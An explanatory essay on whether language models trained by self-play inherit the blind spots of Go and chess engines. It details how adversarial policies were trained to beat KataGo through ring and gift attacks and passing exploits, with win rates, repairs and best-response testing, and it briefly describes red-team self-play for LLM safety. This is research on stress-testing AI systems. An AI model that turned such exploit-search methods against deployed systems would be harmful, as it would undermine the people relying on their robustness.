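# Do language models trained by self-play inherit the blind spots of Go and chess engines?

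## What self-play is and what it would mean for a blind spot to carry over

Self-play is a way of training an AI system in which its opponents, partners or exercises come from the system itself or from copies that train alongside it. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward. Programs trained this way have found strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and several video games (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*). Developers now use self-play to train language models too. The Go programs lose to some simple strategies that almost never came up in their own games, which raises the question of whether language models acquire similar weaknesses when they train on themselves.

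Training runs in a loop. The program observes a situation, acts, and receives a score for the outcome. An update then makes the actions that led to a good score more likely, and the loop repeats with the updated program playing every side. Researchers call the program's rule for choosing actions its policy.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes how KataGo, a very strong open-source Go program, learns by self-play. A neural network takes the board position as input and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses both to explore some way ahead and pick a move. After KataGo plays a whole game against itself this way, training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search results and its estimate comes closer to the actual outcome. Because KataGo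 is its own opponent, both sides improve at the same pace and the games never become too easy.

Language models reach this loop differently. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of mostly human-written text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Post-training then adapts the model to particular tasks, typically by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and the training algorithm uses the score to update the model. Good human material for this later stage is expensive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) lists human feedback, expert annotations and step-by-step reasoning traces among the things in short supply, and describes a growing family of methods in which models generate their own training data instead.

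In self-play, the learner's own behaviour determines its training distribution, whereas a pretraining corpus stays the same whatever the model does. The training distribution is the mix of situations the learner meets and how often each occurs. Self-play therefore corrects the learner only in situations it reaches.

### Average loss and loss against an opponent

A little notation makes the problem precise. Let s stand for a situation, and let ℓ(s) be the amount the policy loses by its play there, from 0 for faultless play to 1 for throwing away a won game. Let d(s) be how often self-play reaches s. Training pushes down

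average loss = the sum, over all s, of d(s) × ℓ(s).

An opponent who wants to win will not reproduce those frequencies. Write d′(s) for how often the policy ends up in s when a particular opponent does the steering. The figure that matters against a determined adversary is

worst-case loss = the largest value that the sum of d′(s) × ℓ(s) takes for any opponent.

The policy and its mistakes are identical in both lines, and only the frequencies differ.

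Take an invented example. One self-play game in a million reaches a certain type of position, and the program always misplays it and loses a won game. Everywhere else it plays perfectly. The mistake adds one millionth to the average loss, which no training curve would show. Now suppose an opponent learns how to bring about that type of position in 97 games out of 100. The program loses 97 games in 100. (The number is borrowed from life: Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program that beat KataGo at about that rate.)

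The ratio between the two frequencies, 0.97 to one in a million, is 970,000. Loss against an opponent can never exceed the average loss multiplied by the largest such ratio, and in the example it equals that limit. Reinforcement learning theory uses a closely related ratio, the distribution mismatch coefficient, which compares how much time an optimal policy spends in a state with how often training starts there. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that ordinary gradient methods cannot avoid depending on this coefficient, even with perfect information about which way to adjust. One refined method avoids the dependence, but only in the idealised case where the program keeps a separate entry for every state. When a program has to generalise across states, as every neural network must, the coefficient can reappear as a multiplier on its errors.

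Narrow coverage is the general term for the problem when the ratio is large. It means that the training distribution leaves out, or almost leaves out, situations that can arise in use. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) develop a technical sense of coverage for language models in *The Coverage Principle*. They define a model's "coverage profile" as the probability that, for a prompt and response drawn from the data, the data produce that response at least N times as often as the model does. A low value is good, because about N attempts will then usually produce the responses worth having. The paper also shows that next-token prediction tends to produce models with good coverage of whatever their corpus contains.

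However, the coverage profile is also an average. In one of the paper's simplest cases, an event either happens or doesn't, and it happens with a small probability p. A training set with fewer than 1/p examples may well contain no instance of the event, and the model then gives it probability zero. That model's coverage profile is p. If p is one in a million, the model scores almost perfectly even though it treats an event that does happen as impossible.

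### Why playing against oneself does not settle the matter

There are two reasons to expect self-play to remove blind spots. First, the opponent is trained to win, so it should look for mistakes. Wang and colleagues partly agree, saying that self-play will tend to have found the exploits that are easy to discover and trained the program out of them. Second, idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, nobody can exploit a player at equilibrium.

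Real training falls short of the ideal. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that keeps adjusting to its latest self can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without getting any better. Go has far more structure, but a second difficulty also applies there, because the opponent is a copy that shares the learner's misjudgements. If both sides misjudge a doomed group of stones as safe, neither attacks it, and the error doesn't affect the result. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an opponent identical in strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and leave the program stuck.

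### Exploitability and the best-response test

The standard measure of this weakness is exploitability, which Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) define in *Approximate Exploitability*. The best response to a policy is the opposing strategy that holds it to its lowest expected score. Exploitability is the gap between that score and the score that perfect play would guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, perfect play means choosing at random with equal odds, which guarantees an average of 0. A policy of always choosing rock scores −1 against paper, so its exploitability is 1.

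Ordinary matches can miss an exploitable weakness completely, because a player can be strong without being good at punishing a particular opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws rock breaks even on average against one who plays perfectly at random, so a tournament between them would rank them equal. Timbers and colleagues found a milder version of this in Leduc poker, a small variant used in research. A near-perfect player won only about 30% of what the best possible counter-strategy could have won from a badly flawed opponent.

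A computer can calculate the exact best response to a policy in Leduc poker, but not in Go, which has something like 10^170 decision points. The practical substitute is a best-response test, in which researchers freeze the policy, train a new opponent solely to beat it, and record how often the opponent wins and how much computation it needed. Freezing the policy makes it part of the environment, so training the opponent becomes an ordinary learning problem. In Wang and colleagues' version, the opponent can also query the frozen policy's network to predict its replies, but has no access to the network's weights.

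How hard an exploit is to learn is as informative as how often it wins. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, but nobody would call them equally good, and the strong program's exploit is harder to learn.

A best-response test gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a policy is. If the new opponent wins, the weakness is real, but if it fails, either the policy is sound or the search was too weak. Timbers and colleagues faced this ambiguity in chess, where their method beat an early version of a self-taught program but not later ones. They suspected that the attacker never won a game against the later versions and so had no reward to learn from. The absence of known exploits is therefore weak evidence that a policy is sound unless we know how hard people searched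 for them.

### Narrow coverage and brittle concepts

Two different failures can produce the same lost game. One is narrow coverage, as defined above. It can arise as a learner improves, because its games stop containing the situations that beginners create. Timbers and colleagues offer a likely case from Go. Their attacker steered a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, towards nearly full boards that the copy confidently scored as wins but were losses. Their best guess was that the program had met such boards only at the start of training, when it still played badly, and had since lost what it had learned about them.

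The other failure is a brittle concept, a learned rule that works on familiar inputs but fails on unfamiliar ones governed by the same principle. In Go, a connected group of stones comes off the board when the opponent occupies every empty point next to it. A network might judge a group's safety by inspecting small patches of the board one at a time. This would work for the shapes that strong players normally build, but it might fail for a large group that closes into a ring. KataGo's developer proposed a similar explanation for some of the program's failures.

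Narrow training coverage can hide a brittle concept. As long as rings are missing from training, the patch rule and the true rule agree on every training position. Both give the same loss, so no update favours one over the other. When the network later misjudges a ring, the mistake looks like a lack of experience.

Researchers can distinguish narrow coverage from a brittle concept by adding ring-shaped groups to the training games, then testing the program on rings of other sizes, in other corners, and with other stones inside. If the program copes, the only problem was narrow coverage. If it handles only the shapes it trained on, the concept is brittle, and more examples of the same sort will help little. Tseng and colleagues report the second outcome for Go programs, on shapes that human amateurs learn without difficulty. The distinction matters for language models because a vast pretraining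 corpus is an obvious remedy for narrow coverage but a much less certain one for brittle concepts.

### How language models train by self-play

Four kinds of self-play are in use or under study for language models.

In the first, a model writes problems and solves them. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model proposes small programming puzzles and answers them, and a separate program runs the code to check the results.

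Self-play on zero-sum games comes closest to self-play in Go and chess. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, and the rules determine the winner.

In attack and defence self-play for safety training, a model writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and then has to respond to them safely. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a separate reward model to score the exchange. They prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender is safe by the reward model's standard, but they concede that an exact equilibrium is hard to achieve.

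In debate, two copies of a model argue for competing answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* and likened it to AlphaZero with a human judge in place of the rules of Go.

Graders thus range from exact rules to fallible opinions, and the type of grader affects which mistakes the loop can correct. The source of the material also matters. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built *SPADE*, a system in which a model writes entire training environments for itself. They warn that self-play without outside material cannot pose challenges beyond the model's own knowledge and tends to amplify its errors, so they give the model documents from a pretraining corpus when it writes problems.

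### Four questions for every case

Language models make plenty of mistakes that have nothing to do with self-play. A blind spot, in the sense that makes the comparison with Go worthwhile, is a class of inputs on which an otherwise strong system errs systematically and confidently, and to which an opponent can steer it. For such a weakness to carry over from the game programs, self-play must also be what produced it. Four questions test for this:

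1. Do people handle the inputs easily?
2. Can an opponent reach them cheaply?
3. Is the error systematic?
4. Does it come from self-play, and not from pretraining or the architecture?

The comparison with people excludes problems that are merely hard. Every Go program makes mistakes, and a mistake that a good human player would also make is not surprising. Tseng and colleagues use a similar standard, requiring that a program make no game-losing blunder that a human would avoid. They also require that beating the program take a large amount of computation, because an "attacker" with unlimited computation could simply be a stronger player that had trained for longer.

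An error is systematic if it recurs across many inputs that share a describable feature. A single strange answer is not enough, because any system that samples its answers at random will sometimes produce a bad one. If someone can describe the pattern and then produce new examples at will, the error is probably systematic.

The cause of a blind spot is the hardest part to establish. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a very different one, kept the self-play, and found that the weakness remained. This suggests that the architecture isn't the cause, but it doesn't prove that self-play is. For a language model, the natural check is to try the same inputs on the version from before self-play. If that version already failed on them, the cause came before self-play. Another useful comparison is with a copy that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on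 problems written by people.

Most studies of self-play in language models answer only some of these questions, usually because they set out to measure something else. The main evaluation in *SPIRAL*, for instance, uses eight reasoning benchmarks and seven games that the model had not trained on. A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of questions, so a model can score very well and still lose nearly every time to an opponent who trained specifically to beat it.

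## Go and chess engines: what failed and what was ruled out

KataGo's weakness concerns when a group of stones can be captured, which beginners at Go learn in their first lesson. Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. The empty points next to a connected group are its liberties, and the group comes off the board when the opponent fills the last one. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties.

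Most groups branch like a tree, but occasionally one closes into a ring around some of the opponent's stones. The ring has liberties on its outer and inner sides, and the opponent captures it, like any other group, by filling them all. A human player who counts the liberties can see the danger many moves ahead, usually in time to make eyes, connect to safe stones or capture the stones inside the ring.

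KataGo often does none of these. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website where Wang and colleagues publish their games, describes one example. The attacking program plays mostly near the edges, lets KataGo dominate the centre, and leaves some stones in the top left that look dead. At move 74 it starts to use them, and over more than 100 further moves it surrounds a KataGo group that forms a closed loop. Wang and colleagues found that in games of this kind KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and that the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

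### How the attack was found

In their best-response test, Wang and colleagues trained a new network to attack KataGo. The network started from random settings, with no information about rings, and learned by KataGo's own training method, but it played every game against a frozen KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate its target.

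An attacker that starts as a random network loses every game to KataGo, so it has little to learn from. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early, weaker snapshot of KataGo, and moved to a stronger one each time the attacker's win rate passed a threshold. Once the attacker could beat the newest network, they let KataGo search further ahead.

The first attack, which did not involve rings, got KataGo to pass when passing lost it the game. A player in Go may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained with, nobody removes hopeless stones before counting, so an area with a single enemy stone in it earns no points. The attacker secured one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and the attacker won on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search,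 and training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The passing exploit is modest evidence of a blind spot. It depends on a scoring convention that human players rarely use, and it becomes less effective once KataGo searches even a little. It was also easy to fix. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

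They repeated the procedure against this patched version, and the second attacker learned to capture rings. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search, and all 1,000 against the unpatched one. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's, which is a large amount, but it still loses to human amateurs. Since KataGo beats professionals, the attacker's wins are hard to explain unless it is exploiting a specific weakness.

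### Why more search did not help enough

Letting KataGo search for longer, the obvious defence, did not stop the attack. KataGo builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, and researchers measure this effort in visits, the number of search steps per move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that a strong KataGo network needs about 64 visits to play at a superhuman level. The attacker still won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits.

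Wang and colleagues then tested much higher visit counts. The attacker won 82% of 50 games at one million visits per move and 72% of another 50 at ten million. With only 50 games, the true win rate at ten million visits could plausibly be between about 58% and 84%. That many visits takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so it isn't a practical defence.

Search helps less than one might expect because it relies on the same network that makes the mistake. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, rescuing it looks like a wasted move, so the search mostly examines other moves. It finds the capture only when it is a few moves away, which is usually too late. This explanation fits the sudden collapse in KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning, although the experiments do not test it directly.

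The attacker performed best with 128 to 600 search visits, and more visits did not help, so it was evidently not winning by calculating more deeply than KataGo.

### Other programs, and a human with no computer

A weakness in one program might come from a quirk in its code. To check, Wang and colleagues ran the attacker, without retraining it, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the attacker was still predicting its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo, and by ordinary standards a player this weak should never win.

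People adapted the strategy better than the attacking program did. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur, studied its games and then played without computer assistance. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that the team did not run. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move. In another game, he won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, according to the paper, a human professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

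Other players have since used the same attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a program owned by the Chinese company Tencent. So people can easily recognise and reproduce these positions once they know about them, but the weakness was hard to find. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness before a program trained for that purpose did.

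### Three attempts at a repair

The simplest repair is to add the missing positions to KataGo's training. From December 2022, its developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-built positions with a ring attack already under way. This share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players sent in new examples. The repair worked against the original attacker, to which a network from May 2023 lost none of 50 games while using just 32 visits per move.

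Wang and colleagues then resumed training the attacker, using roughly half as much compute as its original training, and it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, in a slightly different way. The repair had increased the compute needed to beat KataGo but had not removed the weakness.

Tseng and colleagues attacked later KataGo networks, and a retrained ring attacker won 65% of games against the version from December 2023. They also trained another attacker, starting from a network that had not yet learned the ring attack, and it found a new "gift attack". In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the attacker's stones that had looked dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list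 of the moves that the rule forbids. The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it fared worse than ring attacks against deeper search. Wu added both attacks to the training positions, but the network from May 2024 lost 56% of its games to an attacker that built larger, more elongated rings.

For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. Each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained against, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against the final version, even at 65,536 visits.

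A more revealing test used an attacker that had never played against the intermediate defenders. It too began from the stage before rings, and it rediscovered the ring attack using less than 5% of the defender's computation. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the nine rounds did provide some protection when KataGo had time to search.

The third repair replaced the network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points, and information from the far side of a large group has to pass through many layers. Because of this limitation, Wu suspects that KataGo judges safety by a local rule. In an invented example of such a rule, each stone passes a running count of liberties to the next stone. The count includes each liberty once in a group with two ends, but in a ring it can go round again, so four liberties may be counted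 as eight.

A vision transformer does not have this restriction because it can directly combine information from any two points on the board. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch, only on games it played against itself. At 32,768 visits it reached the level of top human players, and it won two of three games against professionals. A retrained ring attacker still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

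The table compares these results with those for the unrepaired network that Wang and colleagues attacked. All the other rows come from Tseng and colleagues. The percentages can't be used to rank the repairs because the amount of search varies.

| Version under attack | Attacker trained to beat it | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no training on rings | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
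| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separate new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

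### Which explanations remain

Other teams' programs fail in the same way as KataGo, so a bug specific to KataGo cannot explain these results. The failure does not require convolution, although Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid it.

Narrow coverage explains part of the failure. Rings are very rare in normal play, and adding them to training taught KataGo to beat the attackers it had seen. But the defenders had to learn more or less one at a time the variants that emerged over the nine rounds, although a human finds them all about equally easy to handle. This suggests a brittle concept that ordinary self-play had not corrected.

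It is less clear why the concept is brittle. Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely cause but accept that the cause may be deep learning in general. Tony Wang, first author on the original attack paper, described a similar split in an online discussion. Some specialists in multi-agent learning consider it textbook knowledge that simple self-play produces exploitable players, whereas Wu theorizes that the network is partly responsible.

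The experiments cannot show whether self-play causes the blind spot, because the networks that Wang, Tseng and their colleagues trained attackers against had all learned by self-play. They would need to be compared with a network of similar strength that learned some other way and faced an attacker with the same budget. If that network also misjudged rings, self-play would no longer be the leading explanation. Training against a varied population of opponents and using methods that aim directly at an equilibrium would also be useful tests. Researchers have used one such equilibrium method to play Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, but Tseng and colleagues mention both approaches only as future work for Go.

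More training against attacks might also work. Every repair made successful attacks harder, and defending against a known attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Faster ways of generating attacks might therefore let a defender train on enough variants to learn the general rule.

### KataGo today and the human wins of 2026

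The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and training has continued since. In Frank Lantz's *go lives* (2026), the Go teacher Nate Morse describes an online community that collects positions KataGo misjudges so that KataGo can train on them. Current networks have had two more years of correction and probably handle the familiar rings well. They may still be vulnerable, because the networks of 2023 and 2024 also resisted the old attackers and then lost to new ones. Only a new best-response test would show whether the weakness is gone.

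In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap. He played Black and placed two stones before White's first move. KataGo, playing White, received only half a point for moving second, when about 7.5 would be fair in an even game. Morse values Shin's total advantage at around 18 points.

The time limits also favoured Shin. The Chinese newspaper *Yangcheng Evening News* reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that he had five hours per game plus extra time for each move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. According to Morse, the organisers had lowered some of the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap.

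Shin lost the first game and won the next two by 4.5 and 11.5 points. He planned to protect his lead. In the second game he chose a long, well-known opening sequence that filled a corner and left less of the board to fight over. Morse thinks KataGo went into it because the complications would be very hard for anyone meeting them for the first time, whereas Shin had memorised the answers. In the third game he avoided a large-scale fight and built up territory, according to the Chinese news site Guancha in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

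None of these accounts mentions a ring or any other known exploit. KataGo also didn't show the false confidence seen in the ring attack, since the estimate at the start of the third game put Shin's chance of winning at 99%. He won by giving back less than his head start, losing about 7 of his 18 points in the final game. The result was exceptional, since FineArt wins roughly 90% of its casual games against professionals at the same handicap. But it is better evidence of the gap between the best human and KataGo in ordinary play than of blind spots. Pelrine, a far weaker player than Shin, won while giving KataGo nine stones.

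A month later Ke Jie, a former world number one who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people could now beat the strongest programs by pretending to be stupid. The Chinese outlet Sanyan Caijing reported his remarks in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). Ke said that researchers had set a very weak program against a strong one, and that people then found they could copy the weak one. According to Ke, they play in a disorderly way, the strong program follows along, and it eventually collapses, even with a nine-stone advantage. He said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the flaw.

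His description closely matches the ring attack, including the nine stones, and is probably a retelling of it. He did not say which program or version he meant, so his remarks are not evidence about the networks of 2026. The word "disorderly" is also misleading. The ring attack looks clumsy, but it needs a particular structure built over a hundred moves or more. Wang and colleagues tried several simple scripted strategies against the patched KataGo, and none worked well.

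### Chess

The evidence from chess concerns misjudged positions more than lost games. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by self-play. They compared its evaluations of pairs of positions that must have the same value, so they could find errors without knowing the correct evaluation. For example, swapping left and right on the board does not change a position's value if neither side can still castle. The engine usually evaluated both positions similarly, but in rare cases it favoured one side in the first position and the other side in its equivalent.

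Fortresses are a more systematic problem. In a fortress, the side with fewer pieces sets up a barrier that the stronger side can never break, so the game is a draw. An engine may keep reporting a winning advantage because each position looks good and the search never reaches a point where the lack of progress becomes obvious. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested AlphaZero on difficult puzzles, including fortresses devised by the mathematician Roger Penrose. A group of AlphaZero variants trained to play in different styles solved twice as many of the puzzles as a single AlphaZero. This gives some support to the idea that playing only against oneself leaves gaps.

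Chess, however, is an imperfect parallel to the ring attack in two ways. First, neither study trained an opponent to steer a strong engine into these positions from the start of a game and win. The closest attempt, the best-response test by Timbers and colleagues, succeeded only against an early version of a self-taught chess program. Second, a fortress typically turns the engine's expected win into a draw, whereas a captured ring loses the game.

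Fortress errors are also harder to attribute to self-play. Chess engines with evaluation rules written by people misjudged fortresses long before AlphaZero existed. Limited search and an emphasis on material are enough to produce the error, with or without self-play.

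## Game agents that learned from people first: AlphaGo, AlphaStar and Diplomacy

KataGo learned Go without studying human games. A language model first trains on an enormous amount of human writing, which might fill the gaps that self-play leaves. Several game programs built between 2016 and 2022 offer a rough check on this idea, because they first learned to imitate people and then trained by self-play.

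### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, DeepMind's first strong Go program. AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network, a policy network that suggested moves and a value network that estimated who would win. The policy network first learned to predict human moves in about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server. It then improved by playing against itself, and the value network learned from self-play games. During a match, a search procedure combined the two networks.

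In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade, by four games to one. Hassabis (2016), DeepMind's chief executive, describes AlphaGo's one loss in his match diary, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*. AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the fourth game, until Lee played move 78, which commentators called brilliant. AlphaGo replied with a mistake and resigned about 100 moves later.

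The defeat did not surprise David Silver, who led the research. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020 that in roughly one game in five, AlphaGo developed what the team called a delusion, misjudging part of a position for tens of moves. Silver had predicted a 4–1 result for this reason. If delusions occur independently at that rate, a five-game match will contain at least one about two times in three, even if the opponent isn't looking for one.

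This makes the fourth game a poor match for the ring attack on KataGo. Rings almost never came up in KataGo's own games, whereas AlphaGo's delusions were common enough for its developers to estimate their frequency. The position was also hard for people, since it took an exceptional move by a world-class player to reach it. Nobody has described a feature that would let other players produce such positions at will.

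Still, learning from people first did not prevent the delusions and may have contributed to them. Silver traced them partly to the human data and partly to the search and the learning algorithm. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presents a later version, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. According to Silver, it beat an earlier AlphaGo 100 games to none.

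The team had also collected 100 positions that triggered delusions. In *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, an interview with Communications of the ACM, Silver said that AlphaZero, a later self-taught program, judged all 100 correctly without special training on them. When the team restarted training from new random settings, the program corrected the same delusions in roughly the same order.

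This is good evidence that more self-play can remove errors a program keeps running into. It is much weaker evidence about errors an attacker has to search for, because the 100 positions came from the failures of an older program. KataGo learns much as AlphaZero does, and Wang and colleagues found its weakness only by training an opponent to look for one.

Silver acknowledged this limit. After the fourth game he said that internal tests alone had trouble finding weaknesses, according to the Korean outlet beSUCCESS. In a 2017 Reddit Q&A he added that some weaknesses would always remain because perfect play is out of reach. He also accepted on the podcast that correcting one error can create another. His argument that self-play still leads to perfect play applies only to an idealised program that stores every position separately.

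### AlphaStar and the use of human replays

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of the map. DeepMind's program AlphaStar chose among roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) explain why self-play from scratch gets stuck in such a game. Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. To discover that aircraft are worth building, it would have to find, by chance, a precise sequence of actions thousands of steps long.

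AlphaStar overcame this obstacle by learning from human games. Its network first learned to predict people's actions in 971,000 recorded games, all by players in the top 22%. This imitation network alone played better than 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning then started from this network and penalized the agent when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. Agents sometimes also earned extra reward for following the opening and mix of units from a randomly chosen human game.

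Vinyals and colleagues measured what each use of human data contributed, testing on one map with one pairing of the game's three factions and training for less time than in the full project. On their rating scale, a player that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "Very Easy" computer opponent scores 418.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
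| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| As above, plus the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| As above, plus the reward for following human strategies | 1,540 |

When trained without human games, AlphaStar was weaker than the easiest built-in opponent. The experiment therefore cannot show which blind spots a strong, entirely self-taught AlphaStar would have had.

The table also shows that starting from human play did little by itself. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning added only 84 points to imitation, and introducing the penalty added another 380. This is probably because an unconstrained agent soon abandons many of the strategies it learned from people and has no practical way to rediscover them.

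### The AlphaStar league

Besides the penalty, AlphaStar used a league, a growing collection of current agents and frozen copies of earlier ones. The main agents, which DeepMind intended to enter in matches, played about a third of their games against the latest versions of themselves. They played most of the rest against past members of the league, and met difficult opponents more often. If w is the agent's win rate against an opponent, the probability of facing that opponent was proportional to (1 − w)^p, where a larger p favours hard opponents more strongly. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time, and an opponent it always beats never comes up.

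This rule shifts training from average loss towards worst-case loss, but it can only draw on strategies that some league member already plays. DeepMind therefore added agents trained only to find weaknesses. Main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents, which in effect tested those agents against a best response throughout training. When an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached its time limit, a frozen copy joined the league and the exploiter started again from the imitation network. League exploiters looked for strategies that would beat every member of the league. The full run lasted 44 days and created almost 900 players.

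The exploiters made a large difference. In the simplified experiments, main agents training without them reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues also compared whole leagues, letting each side choose the mix of players that was hardest to exploit. The score rose from 6% for main agents alone to 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both kinds.

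Another comparison shows how a rating can hide a weakness. Agents trained by plain self-play were rated 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 for agents that also faced past opponents. But the plain self-play agents won only 46% of games against the past version of themselves that was hardest to beat, compared with 71% for the others.

The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official game server in 2019. It played under anonymous accounts, and the researchers cut short one phase of testing after players identified it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these tests do not directly measure how well AlphaStar would do against people who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

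There is little firm evidence from human opponents either. An early version of AlphaStar won ten exhibition games against two professionals in December 2018, and a prototype with a more restricted view of the map then lost a game to one of them, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. One loss does not establish an exploit that others could repeat. Even repeated losses to top professionals would not necessarily point to a blind spot, because those players may simply be stronger. An expert quoted in a news report by Garisto (2019) considered AlphaStar far from world-champion level.

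The exploiters started by imitating human play, and the penalty discouraged them from moving far from it. They were probably good at finding attacks that a skilled person might try, but less good at finding attacks as unlike human play as the ring attack. The program that discovered the ring attack had started from random play.

### Why self-taught Diplomacy agents failed with other players

Go and StarCraft are two-player contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player needs 18 to win. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. One player's unit can support another player's attack, and progress is very difficult without this help. The "no-press" version forbids conversation, so players can communicate only through their moves.

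Cooperation creates a problem that more self-play cannot solve. Suppose Austria and Italy can capture a province only if one attacks and the other supports. This gives two Nash equilibria: Austria attacks and Italy supports, or the reverse. A self-play run will settle on one of them more or less by accident, and every copy of the agent will then follow it. If an agent from another run has settled on the other, both may attack or both may support, and the capture fails.

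In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. They tested it against SearchBot, an agent that Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) built from human games in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. One DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot scored 11% of the points, and one SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored 1.1%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each, so both agents did badly when surrounded by players with different habits.

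The researchers then trained a second DORA in the same way from a different random start. When a single agent from one run played six from the other, it scored 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which run it came from. So DORA had learned to cooperate with itself, and its difficulty was not with human habits in particular.

### A penalty for leaving human play

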